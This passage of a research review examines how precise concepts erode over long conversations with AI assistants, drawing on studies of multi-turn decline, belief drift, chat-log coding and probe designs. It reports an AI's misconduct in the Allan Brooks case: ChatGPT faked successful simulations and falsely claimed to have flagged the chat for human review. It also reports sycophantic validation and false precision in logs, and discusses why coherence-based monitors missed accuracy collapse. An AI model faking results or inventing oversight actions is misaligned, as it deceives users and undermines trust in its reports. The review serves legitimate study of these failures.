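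Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had clearly hurt the result. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. Most replacements made no difference, and late replies mattered about as much as early ones. Some of the improvements were probably luck, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and made about six attempts on each, and another attempt can succeed by chance. When they retested 60 of the largest effects twice, only 43 went in the same direction every time.

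The method could still help find the turn where a distinction disappeared. A researcher could replace the assistant's "Yes, it was reliable" with "Acknowledged", replay the manager's later messages, and see whether the assistant still proposes to review only low-confidence answers. The researcher would need to repeat this several times, and the replay would not capture how the different reply might have changed what the manager wrote next.

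Models also tend to repeat their earlier behaviour. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, gave models series of similar questions and recorded whether each reply showed a certain behaviour, such as refusing to answer. They measured persistence by adding two probabilities:

persistence = P(present now | present last time) + P(absent now | absent last time)

If the previous reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. On one set of risky requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and answered 67% of the time after answering, which gives 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The sums were 1.14 and 1.33 for agreeing with the user's suggestions, and about 1.12 for factual errors. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers did not test on refusals, had sums between 0.99 and 1.40.

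But similar questions tend to get similar answers even from a model with no memory. When Simhi and colleagues varied only what came before the question, the sums for refusals by Llama 3.1 8B were 1.17 and 1.05. Much of the original effect may have come from the questions. An assistant that has called the system "reliable" once may well do so again, but these experiments are only modest evidence that the first use makes the second more likely.

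The researchers also compared the open models' average internal states. Those for refusals and ordinary answers were 34 to 67 degrees apart, while those for right and wrong answers were only 6 to 14 degrees apart. A similar measurement might show whether a model still represents accuracy and calibration differently after it has begun to call both "reliable". This measurement would require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

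### One hundred turns of bookkeeping

Most of these conversations had fewer than 20 turns. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested dialogues of 100 turns. Each was about a budget, stock in several warehouses, the contents of laboratory containers, or a chain of project milestones. In every turn, the user reported some changes and asked a question, such as how many crates of a certain part warehouse B now held. A program calculated the exact answer from the same events, so Şenol could check every reply.

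A falling score would mean little if the questions became harder during the dialogue. Şenol therefore sorted the questions into 12 difficulty levels and first tested each model on single questions to find levels that suited it. Some dialogues stayed easy throughout, and others became harder at set points. The table shows the share of correct answers in 30 dialogues per model.

| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100, verified summary |
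|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Accuracy collapsed even in the dialogues that stayed easy, where it was 0.10 to 0.14 after turn 20.

The last column comes from a control condition in which the model saw only the user's latest message and a program-written summary of the correct state. For the question about crates, the summary would give the current stock of that part in warehouse B. In this condition, accuracy after turn 20 of the easy dialogues was 0.82 to 0.86.

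The control shows that the models could answer the questions when they had the right figures, but not why they failed otherwise. The summary shortens the input, removes the model's earlier mistakes and supplies the correct totals, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. An ordinary chat assistant has no program to write such a summary, and if the model wrote the summary itself, it could repeat its earlier errors.

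A smaller experiment more closely isolated the effect of the model's own replies. Şenol used 48 arithmetic problems, each split over four to nine turns, and either kept the replies in the model's input or left them out. Keeping them lowered final success from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral 7B. Mistral often continued asking for information after the user had supplied all of it. Llama 4 Scout's success rate fell from 96% to 85%, but this difference could be due to chance.

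### Why coherence scores gave no warning

Users of a real assistant don't have an answer key, so Şenol looked for signs of trouble in the replies. *Consistency* is how often repeated attempts at the same turn give the same answer. *Stability* is how similar the reasoning in those attempts is, measured with embeddings. *Coherence* is 1 minus the average probability, estimated by a contradiction checker, that one step of the reasoning contradicts the next. Şenol could calculate all three only for GPT-4o-mini, because the research budget did not cover repeated attempts by the other models.

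| Score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy nearly disappeared while coherence fell slightly and stability rose. Consistency fell more than coherence, but too late to help. Between turns 6 and 15, it rose while accuracy halved. A model with the wrong total for warehouse B can reason from that total without contradicting itself and reach the same wrong answer on every attempt.

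Şenol also tested whether five automatic alarm methods could detect a decline. One of them, CUSUM, adds up departures from a normal level and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. Şenol set the thresholds so that no more than 5% of dialogues with constant difficulty should cause an alarm. A score counted as an early warning only if it triggered an alarm before accuracy did in more than one model.

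No score passed. When the input included the full conversation, accuracy began to fall at the first turn, even in the dialogues meant to define normal behaviour, so the alarms had no period of stable accuracy to use as a baseline. Şenol therefore also tried the alarms on the dialogues with verified summaries, where accuracy dropped only when the questions became harder. In the 18 dialogues where difficulty increased, a rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 11 for Llama 3 70B and 16 for Gemma 3 12B. In the 12 where difficulty stayed the same, it still raised an alarm in 6 for Llama and 3 for Gemma.

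The original monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, even though some of the changes came at turn 34. Şenol later built a faster version. Its coherence alarm caught the change in only 5 to 8 of 18 dialogues per model, and usually later than an alarm based on accuracy did.

Even a monitor with the answer key would struggle, because a single dialogue contains so little data. Suppose a monitor tracks the share of correct answers over the last W turns, averaged over m dialogues. It can detect a drop of size δ only if

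δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. The two z values are standard statistical constants set by the false-alarm rate α and the detection rate β. With accuracy of 80% before the drop, a window of 20 turns, 5% false alarms and 80% detection, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one dialogue, 10 for six dialogues and 5 for 18. Checking at each of 67 turns raises the figure for one dialogue to 38 points. In Şenol's simulations of the actual alarms, one dialogue was enough to detect only drops of about 50 points, but the scheduled changes in difficulty had lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points.

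The same arithmetic applies to a conversation about reliability. If a key term occurs ten times and a reviewer judges each use as precise or imprecise, the share of precise uses would have to drop from 80% to about 46% for a single comparison to detect the drop dependably. Combining many sessions would help a company find out whether its assistant tends to blur terms, but it wouldn't help a manager who has only one session.

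The size of the collapse Şenol found probably doesn't carry over to conceptual distinctions. When a model tracks stock, one wrong update can make all the later totals wrong, but the difference between accuracy and calibration stays the same throughout a conversation, and anyone can look it up. The three models were also weak by current standards. A stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, did too well even on the hardest questions for the test to be informative.

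The failure of coherence scores is more likely to generalize, because it follows from what the scores measure. The insurance conversation also stays coherent throughout.

Şenol recommends keeping the facts of a task in a verified record outside the conversation and sending them with each request. Participants could do the same with a short list of agreed distinctions, but a person would have to check the list because no program can calculate it the way it calculates stock levels.

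### Changes in stance

A model's opinions can shift during a long session even if its abilities do not. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. The researchers picked unsafe requests on which the two models disagreed, so ordinary conversations would probably cause less change.

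Models also changed their positions after reading, even when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive writers, models changed between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of their positions on political questions. When models did their own research on the same writers, they changed only 1.7% to 10.8%, perhaps because they collected short excerpts instead of long texts.

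Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position. During persuasion, stated positions changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Tests for erosion should therefore measure both, since an assistant might still define calibration correctly when asked but draft a rule that ignores it.

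To find out which parts of a text caused the shifts in opinion, the researchers hid the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each question. This had no consistent effect, and they concluded that the text's overall framing mattered more than particular facts. Li and colleagues, by contrast, often changed a result by removing a single reply. If erosion works more like the shifts in opinion, there may be no single sentence in a transcript that an investigator can identify as the cause.

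A model can change its stance without losing precision. For example, it may come to oppose a policy but still distinguish the policy's parts as well as it did before. Precision can also decline while the stance stays the same, as it would if the manager and the assistant favoured a spring launch throughout but their reasons for it became vaguer.

### Changes in style

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, usually with one assigned to each side. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4.1. Another model scored every message. Between the first three turns and the last three, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. The share of each message devoted to rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%, and hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from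 0 to 1.

Hedging may have dropped because qualifiers were lost, or because many debates ended in mutual compliments, which don't need hedging. GPT-4o mini, for example, repeatedly praised its partner's commitment. As with the news article that Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed, counting hedges can't show whether the claims they qualified are still there.

The models' vocabulary also shrank. In the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap in wording between consecutive replies rose to between 0.67 and 0.85, where 1 means identical. Yet the embeddings of consecutive replies did not become more alike, and in some cases grew further apart. A monitor would therefore have detected a narrowing conversation if it tracked vocabulary, but not if it tracked embeddings.

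Agreement sometimes grew without the models' positions moving closer together. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral answers on a questionnaire, while Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout. Agreement is also a poor sign of erosion in ordinary work, because people who solve a problem together should end up agreeing about it.

Unlike the insurance conversation, a debate about banning phones in schools included an intervention. Claude Haiku remarked that the two models had reached a comfortable consensus and asked, "Have we actually stress-tested this consensus?" The warning did little good, because its partner, a Gemini model, praised the insight and went on agreeing.

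### Steady decay or a stable level?

If precision decays steadily, every extra hour of conversation adds to the damage. If it settles at some level, most of the damage happens early and a check after the first part of a session would find it. *Drift No More?* makes the case for a stable level. The researchers compared a model's predictions for the next word with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the user's original goal. At each turn, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

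D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability the tested model gives a possible next word y, p(y) is the probability GPT-4.1 gives it, and the sum covers all possible words. Suppose that, after "the system is", GPT-4.1 gives "accurate" a probability of 90% and "reliable" 10%, while the tested model gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence would be 0 if the two models made identical predictions.

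In one of the two tasks, Llama and Qwen models had to keep writing three formal bullet points while the user pressed them to be more conversational. In the other, they played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence rose and fell from turn to turn but did not keep growing. To estimate where it would settle, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + bD

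If b is negative, divergence D tends to move toward −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4, and it was 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7. In some conversations, divergence began to rise again after a reminder.

A negative b is weak evidence for a force that pulls the model back, because random variation also produces one when an unusually high reading is followed, as it normally is, by a lower one. The bullet-point conversations lasted only eight turns, and all the tested models date from 2024 or earlier. A steady gap may also reflect permanent differences between a Llama model and GPT-4.1 that are unrelated to the conversation.

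A more basic weakness of the measure for detecting erosion is that GPT-4.1 receives the same transcript as the tested model. If the participants have been saying "reliable" for an hour, both models will probably predict "reliable" as the next word, and the divergence will be small.

Other experiments fit a plateau better than steady decay, but the plateau can be very low. Şenol's models lost most of their accuracy within 20 turns and then stayed near 0.1 for the remaining 80. Laban and Hayashi found that splitting an instruction into eight pieces did not make models much less reliable than splitting it into two. The number of surviving details in the rewriting chains also levelled off eventually. However, Ko and Geiping's debates were still moving away from their original topics after 20 turns, and the actions in Geng and colleagues' experiment were still changing after ten rounds.

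None of these curves shows whether a distinction survives over time, and none of the conversations included a human user, so the results don't settle the dispute for conceptual erosion. The curves do suggest that a study should test participants several times, starting soon after they agree on a distinction. With only one test at the end, researchers could not tell a slow decline from a loss in the first ten minutes.

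## Records of real conversations

Most experiments on long conversations used a program or a second model in place of the user. Logs of deployed assistants record what real people wrote, and researchers have now coded some of these logs on a large scale. They were looking for delusions and harmful dependence, so they would rarely have noticed a conversation whose only problem was a lost distinction. Researchers looking for loss of conceptual precision would still have to sample and code logs in much the same way.

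### A random sample of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About 62% used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predates the models of late 2026. Among other things, they measured *reality distortion potential*, a conversation's potential to leave the user with false beliefs.

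To protect privacy, models read the conversations in place of people. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, using written definitions with examples. It also described what happened in the conversations. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group.

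About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe reality distortion potential. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and either made remarks like "you've opened my eyes" or acted on the belief.

These rates are rough. One person labelled 350 items from 50 conversations to check Opus 4.5's ratings, which matched the person's 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The rates are also so low that a few false alarms would greatly distort them. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one in 150 of the conversations that Haiku 4.5 passed on as "severe", most of the reported severe cases would be mistakes, and 50 conversations are too few to rule that out.

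Haiku 4.5 would probably have discarded the insurance conversation as technical work. Even if Haiku had kept it, Opus 4.5 would probably have rated it "none", because the assistant said nothing false about the test and the definitions exclude wrong calculations and other failed tasks.

### False precision

Opus 4.5 also coded how the distortion arose, using 132 summaries covering 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Most often, the assistant validated what the user already believed. The second most common mechanism was *false precision*, in which the assistant gives unwarranted detail about things nobody can know. Invented facts were less common than either.

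In one group of conversations, users asked whether somebody was attracted to them. The assistant treated glances, emoji and the timing of messages as proof, and often gave the likelihood of attraction as a percentage. A user might start by distinguishing friendliness from romantic interest. An answer such as "there is an 85% chance that he feels something for you" loses that distinction because "feels something" covers both, although the percentage makes the answer sound more exact.

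The same thing could happen in the insurance office. Suppose the assistant averages the system's 90% accuracy and 99% stated confidence, and reports that it is "94.5% reliable". That figure sounds more rigorous than "usually right", but it merges two properties and isn't a percentage of anything. A system with 99% accuracy and 90% stated confidence would get the same score, although it makes a tenth as many mistakes and is underconfident rather than overconfident.

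A reviewer can catch this by asking what somebody counted to get each figure, and out of how many. "90%" passes, because it means 90 correct answers to 100 questions, but "94.5%" does not. For a prediction, the reviewer can ask what would prove it wrong. A program that treated numbers as a sign of precision would miss the problem.

The ranking of causes is less certain than the existence of the pattern. The definitions given to Opus 4.5 listed specific probabilities, such as an "80 percent chance", as a warning sign, so conversations containing them were more likely to be among the 7,200. Opus 4.5 also coded summaries of whole groups of conversations, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that some summaries did not match the conversations they covered.

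### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied chat logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. They found participants through a public survey, word of mouth, journalists and the Human Line Project, which runs a community for people in this position. They left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions. This left 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the logs identified the model, it was usually GPT-4o (81%) or GPT-5 (12%).

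After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drafted 53 codes and reduced them to 28. Each code describes something a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot has feelings. Gemini 3 Flash read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted a code. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, except for the codes about harm and a few others, which required at least 9.

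The researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. Agreement among the people, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was .613. Agreement between Gemini and the majority was .566, so the model did almost as well as another person might have. But Gemini had already picked out half of these messages as matches. On the other half, which the researchers drew at random, its agreement with the majority was only .448. Gemini found 49 matches in that half, 30 of them false alarms, while the majority found 25.

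Error rates like these would be a serious problem in a search for something rare. Suppose 1% of messages contain a lost distinction. With the error rates from the random half, a model would find 76% of them but also flag 12% of the other messages, so only about six in 100 flagged messages would be real cases. People would have to check the flagged messages. Moore and colleagues did this for their two most sensitive codes, and confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 flagged for violence.

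### Codes that might register a lost distinction

Most of the 28 codes concern the relationship between user and chatbot or the user's state of mind, including praise, romantic interest, loneliness and thoughts of suicide. A chatbot can flatter someone in every message and still use terms precisely. The codes in the table are more closely related to conceptual precision. The last two columns give kappa, based on 20 messages per code.

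| Code | How it might register a loss | Gemini and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot uses metaphysical themes | A technical word has taken on a mystical sense | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| User uses metaphysical themes | The same, in the user's messages | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | One word replaces two in the restatement | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | It gives false precision about something nobody can verify | 0.25 | 0.38 |
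| Chatbot explains away counterevidence | It dismisses a reminder about calibration | – | −0.07 |

The codes for metaphysical themes are the most promising, because whether they apply depends on the sense in which a word is used. They cover "recursion", "emergence" and "resonance" in mystical contexts, but not a programmer saying they are stuck on recursion. If a user began by discussing recursion in programming and ended by discussing it as a spiritual process, the codes should start to apply roughly where the meaning changed. A change in the meaning of "reliable" would be harder to detect, since both of its senses are ordinary in a discussion of software.

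Gemini applied the restatement code to 36% of chatbot messages. A reviewer can use the code to find places where a merger might have happened, but it doesn't distinguish a faithful restatement from one that lost something. The code for misrepresented abilities includes overstated certainty, so it overlaps with false precision, but agreement on that code was poor. (The paper's text gives an even lower kappa for Gemini, 0.08.) The 20 messages contained no example of dismissed counterevidence that most raters accepted, so it is unknown how well Gemini recognizes it.

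A more basic obstacle is that Gemini processed only four messages at a time. The manager separated accuracy from calibration an hour before "reliable" became the term used in the conversation, so someone reading only four late messages would have no reason to suspect that a distinction had been lost. To look for such losses, an annotator would need a list of the early distinctions alongside each later message.

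One participant, who began by using the chatbot to write fiction, came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. This person had clearly lost the distinction between playing a character and being one. But the result was a plainly false belief, and erosion can occur without one.

### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025. He came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, draws on his complete logs, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

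The reporters asked the mathematician Terence Tao whether the ideas had any merit. Tao said the work blurred "precise technical math terminology with more informal interpretations of the same words". His comment was brief and did not cover when each word changed meaning.

"Proof" may be an example. Brooks wanted proof that the theory worked, and ChatGPT ran simulations, including an attempt to crack encryption. At first it wrote real programs, but when these made little progress it faked success. A mathematician at a US federal agency later asked Brooks for proof of the security flaws he claimed to have found. "Proof" could mean a mathematical argument, an attack that others can repeat, a simulation, or a chatbot's report that a simulation had worked. Only the first two would have justified warning anyone. But the article doesn't quote Brooks's request, and he may never have used the word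 as a mathematician would, in which case he lacked the stricter concept and could not have lost it during the conversation.

The theory's name also changed when Brooks mistyped "chronoarithmics" as "chromoarithmics" and ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment, according to the news site Futurism. This shows how easily a central term can change without anyone proposing the change, but there is no sign that the meaning changed as well.

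The clearest excerpts concern the word "flag". They come from *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), in which Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the same logs. Brooks eventually realized that the discovery was false and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT said it would pass the conversation on for review. When Brooks doubted this, it said his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had added a manual one. A few hours later it reported "multiple critical flags" and a "high-severity incident" awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't request a human review and can't see whether an automatic flag exists.

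The answers blurred the difference Brooks needed to know, between "a program may have marked this conversation" and "a person will read it". Yet each answer was more specific than the last, and the second distinguished automatic from manual flags, so measuring precision by counting distinctions would have shown an improvement.

Blurred words were only part of what went wrong in Brooks's conversation. ChatGPT also made many false claims, which someone with the right knowledge could have checked one by one, whereas every statement in the insurance conversation passes such a check. Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of it was real. The manager has none, because nothing in the insurance conversation seems strange.

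### What logs leave out

Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for distortion because a transcript rarely shows what the user believes. User ratings are a poor measure of distortion. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. This suggests that users are also unlikely to complain about losing a distinction they no longer remember.

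Logs also don't show what would have happened without the AI. Moore and colleagues found that after a chatbot implied it was sentient, conversations went on more than 50% longer than after other messages. Such claims may prolong conversations, or chatbots may make them because a conversation is long. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI alleges that Brooks had used ChatGPT as an ordinary tool for nearly two years. Even if that is right, comparing his earlier and later use doesn't isolate a cause, because both ChatGPT and his life changed during that time.

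For a more direct comparison, the reporters gave excerpts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described the theory to Gemini in a new conversation, Gemini put the chance that it was true close to 0%. This suggests that the earlier messages mattered more than the choice of model. A new conversation might help less with erosion, because Brooks could tell Gemini exactly what he believed, but a manager who asks a new assistant about "a reliable system" repeats the imprecise word and leaves out the important fact.

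We can't tell from either study how often ordinary users lose distinctions. Moore and colleagues' participants took part because they had been harmed, and two of them supplied 48% of the messages. The cases are also not fully independent because, according to the paper, Brooks helped to find participants. Sharma and colleagues' random sample is much better for estimating frequency, but it covers only one company's users over one week. They also analyzed each conversation separately, so they would not detect when a user made a distinction in one conversation and lost it in a later one.

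Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis, because the conversations are private. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. *Who's in Charge?* lists Anthropic as the affiliation of two of its four authors, but it publishes its prompts and reports results unfavourable to Anthropic.

A better estimate of erosion would start with a random sample of long working conversations in which participants explicitly contrast two terms. Reviewers would then check whether later decisions that depend on the contrast preserve it. If they found no losses in 300 conversations, the true rate would probably be below 1%. If losses were as rare as severe reality distortion potential, reviewers would have to read about 4,000 conversations to expect three cases. Even that sample would leave out distinctions that participants relied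 on but never stated.

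## Testing the participants directly

A *probe* is a question that reveals how a participant currently applies a term. Probes can use new examples, so the result doesn't depend on which words came up in the conversation.

### Questions that expose hidden disagreement

*Illusion of Alignment* uses probes to find out whether people who seem to agree have understood each other. In its opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging a program, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version of the software, but the engineer prepares for its modern successor, PyTorch, and nothing either of them says reveals the mistake.

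A language model reads the transcript and writes multiple-choice questions about what the participants meant. Each participant answers alone. If two of them choose different options, their answers are the evidence of a disagreement, so no model has to decide whether one exists.

To compare models, the researchers needed meetings with known disagreements. GPT-5.4 invented pairs of colleagues with private goals and unstated assumptions, and planted two to four points that the colleagues would understand differently. It then wrote a meeting in which neither said exactly what they meant. Gemini 3 Flash played each colleague and answered the questions, and GPT-5.4 checked whether their answers differed on a planted point.

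The test set had 300 of these meetings. *Precision* is the share of a model's questions that exposed a planted disagreement, leaving out questions that exposed a genuine one nobody had planted. *Recall* is the share of planted disagreements that the questions exposed. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1, as a percentage, for four of the nine general models.

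| Model | Listing hidden disagreements | Writing questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.0 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 |

GPT-5.4 had the best result, 49.5%, and all nine models did better at writing questions than at listing disagreements. These models predate the leading ones of late 2026, but a stronger model may not do much better from the same transcript, because the models mostly lacked information that never came up in the meeting. When the researchers also supplied the colleagues' private goals and assumptions, GPT-5.4 reached 82.0% and even the small Qwen3-8B reached 75.8%.

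The answer options in a question mattered as much as its topic. In one meeting, two colleagues agree to "refresh the graph" that their software uses to find suspicious trades. One wants to rerun the existing program on cleaner data, and the other plans to change how the program builds the graph. GPT-5.4 asked about this phrase, but one of its options combined new data with new program logic, and both colleagues chose it. In a separate experiment, models picked the four most ambiguous expressions in a meeting and then wrote questions about them. GPT-5.4 scored 9.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.9%. The two models picked relevant expressions about equally often, but GPT-5.4 more often put both colleagues' interpretations under one option.

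The researchers also tried the method on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. After each meeting, participants answered questions from three models, saw where their answers differed, and marked whether each difference was a real disagreement that the meeting had left unresolved. IoA-Prober-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for this task, did best. It found 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4, although their F1 scores on the invented meetings were too close to show which model was better (51.8% and 49.5%).

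The figure of 2.89 includes disagreements that at least one participant confirmed. It falls to 1.89 if a majority must confirm them, and to 1.22 if everyone must. The researchers prefer the loosest rule because sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognize the difference. But a question can also make people take sides on something none of them had considered during the meeting, and their later confirmation wouldn't rule that out.

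Specific questions also worked better than a general request to look for problems. Teams of Qwen3-8B agents did 65 tasks that required them to combine information each agent held privately. They got 24.6% right after ordinary discussion, 26.2% after searching for hidden disagreements themselves, and 35.4% after answering IoA-Prober-8B's questions and discussing the ones they disagreed on.

All the participants in these tests were human or simulated colleagues, and each test compared different participants at one moment. Such a comparison can't detect a blurred idea that the manager and the assistant share, so a test for erosion has to compare each participant's answers with their own earlier ones.

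### What can differ within a concept

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) offers a useful checklist for writing such questions. In its example, a client asks for a poster that is "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client imagines bold shapes and little text, while the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both fit the request. The framework divides a person's working idea of a concept into parts that can differ independently. The table applies these parts to "reliable", using invented answers from the manager.

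| Part of the concept | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Features that count | Accuracy and calibration | Accuracy |
| Acceptable values | At least 95% right | At least 90% right |
| Relations between features | High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration | High accuracy implies good calibration |
| Constraints | Staff always check answers about exclusions | No such rule |
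| Goal | As few harmful mistakes as possible | The fastest replies |
| Importance | Calibration matters most | Calibration matters little |
| Broader framing | An instrument to test | An experienced colleague |

The second row is a boundary shift. A manager who can still define calibration correctly may have changed in the third row, so a researcher who asks only for definitions would miss the problem. A change in importance may be reasonable, in which case it isn't erosion.

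Subramonyam and colleagues also list ways to find or repair differences between collaborators' concepts, such as giving an example or counterexample, or asking what would happen under other conditions. They accept any remaining differences that don't affect the task.

They have not tested whether any of this improves people's work. Instead, they reinterpret problems that users reported with three earlier systems, including one that wrote quiz questions about unimportant parts of a textbook. They acknowledge that a conceptual difference may not have caused those problems. They also warn that an AI system's account of how it understands a concept may not match its internal processing, so it makes sense to test the assistant on cases as well as ask it for definitions.

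### Writing contrast cases

A *contrast case* is a short example that falls on one side of a distinction and closely resembles an example on the other side. For the insurance office, a researcher could describe two systems that are equally accurate:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Stated confidence | 98% on 50 answers, 82% on the other 50 | 99% on all 100 |
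| Wrong answers at each level | 1 at 98%, 9 at 82% | 10 at 99% |

For each system, the participant says whether staff who checked only answers with a stated confidence below 95% would see most of the wrong ones. Staff would see nine of the ten wrong answers with system A and none with system B. A participant who judges by accuracy alone has to give the same reply for both systems, and so gets one right and one wrong.

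The researcher can make the test harder by replacing the last row with descriptions of a few sample answers. They could also add a second pair of systems that are equally well calibrated but differ in accuracy, to check whether the person has started judging everything by calibration. The question specifies which difference matters, whereas in card sorting people may group the examples by something irrelevant.

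The researcher could write a matching set of questions about weather forecasts and randomly choose which set each person gets in the early test and which in the late test. If the weather questions were harder and always came last, the results would look like erosion.

### Probing a copy of the conversation

An AI assistant is easier to test repeatedly than a person. The software sends the earlier messages with every request, so a researcher can copy them at any point to create a *forked conversation*, add a probe to the copy, record the reply and delete the copy. The original conversation continues without the probe, so the assistant cannot learn from the probe that anyone is testing its calibration.

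Each probe should get its own copy of the conversation, because a question about one system could influence the reply about another. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so the researcher should repeat each probe several times and record how often the reply is right. Testing 20 cases five times each at six points in a session takes 600 requests, which a program can send automatically.

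To check whether the conversation caused a wrong reply, the researcher should put the same probes to the same model in an empty conversation. If the model gets 95% right there and 60% right in copies of the conversation from the third hour, something in the conversation is the likely cause. The copies have to include any summary that the software has substituted for early messages, since the distinction may have been lost in that summary. Making these copies requires access to exactly what the model receives, which the ordinary chat interface may not provide.

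In some copies, the researcher should ask for a decision instead of a judgment about a case. For example, they could ask the assistant to draft the review rule and then check whether the rule would catch the wrong answers.

### A proposal for a study of erosion

No published study appears to have put these methods together. The following design is a proposal.

Before the study begins, experts who will not take part choose a realistic problem and publish a list of five distinctions that a good solution depends on. They write four contrast cases for each distinction, 20 in total, and then a matching second set.

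Participants read a briefing that explains all five distinctions and then take the first test. People can't lose a distinction they never understood, so the results should show separately what happened to the distinctions each person got right on the first test. Some of those correct answers will be lucky guesses, which will look like losses if the person later gets the same distinction wrong. That should happen equally often in every group, so it would not by itself create a difference between them.

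The researchers then randomly assign people to work on the problem for three hours with an AI assistant, with another person, or alone. If those with an assistant lose more precision than both other groups, the cause is probably something about the assistant, not the length of the task or conversation in general. Pairs of people should type their messages, because talking aloud would add another difference between the groups. People with an assistant may also get far more done in three hours, so the researchers should record how much each group got through.

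At the end, everybody makes a decision that depends on the distinctions and then takes the second test. The researchers probe the assistant throughout in forked conversations.

Experts who don't know which group a participant belonged to then examine every change. They first see a participant's two answers in random order and say which one suits the decision better. After choosing, they read the relevant messages, with names removed, and decide whether the participants announced the change, had a good reason for it, or never discussed it. An unannounced change for the worse with no good reason counts as erosion. The experts may still recognize an AI assistant's style, so the researchers should ask them to guess each participant's group and should report how often they were right.

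### How many sessions the study needs

Suppose that people who work in pairs get 90% of the final cases right, and people with an assistant get 80%. The number of independent judgments that each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
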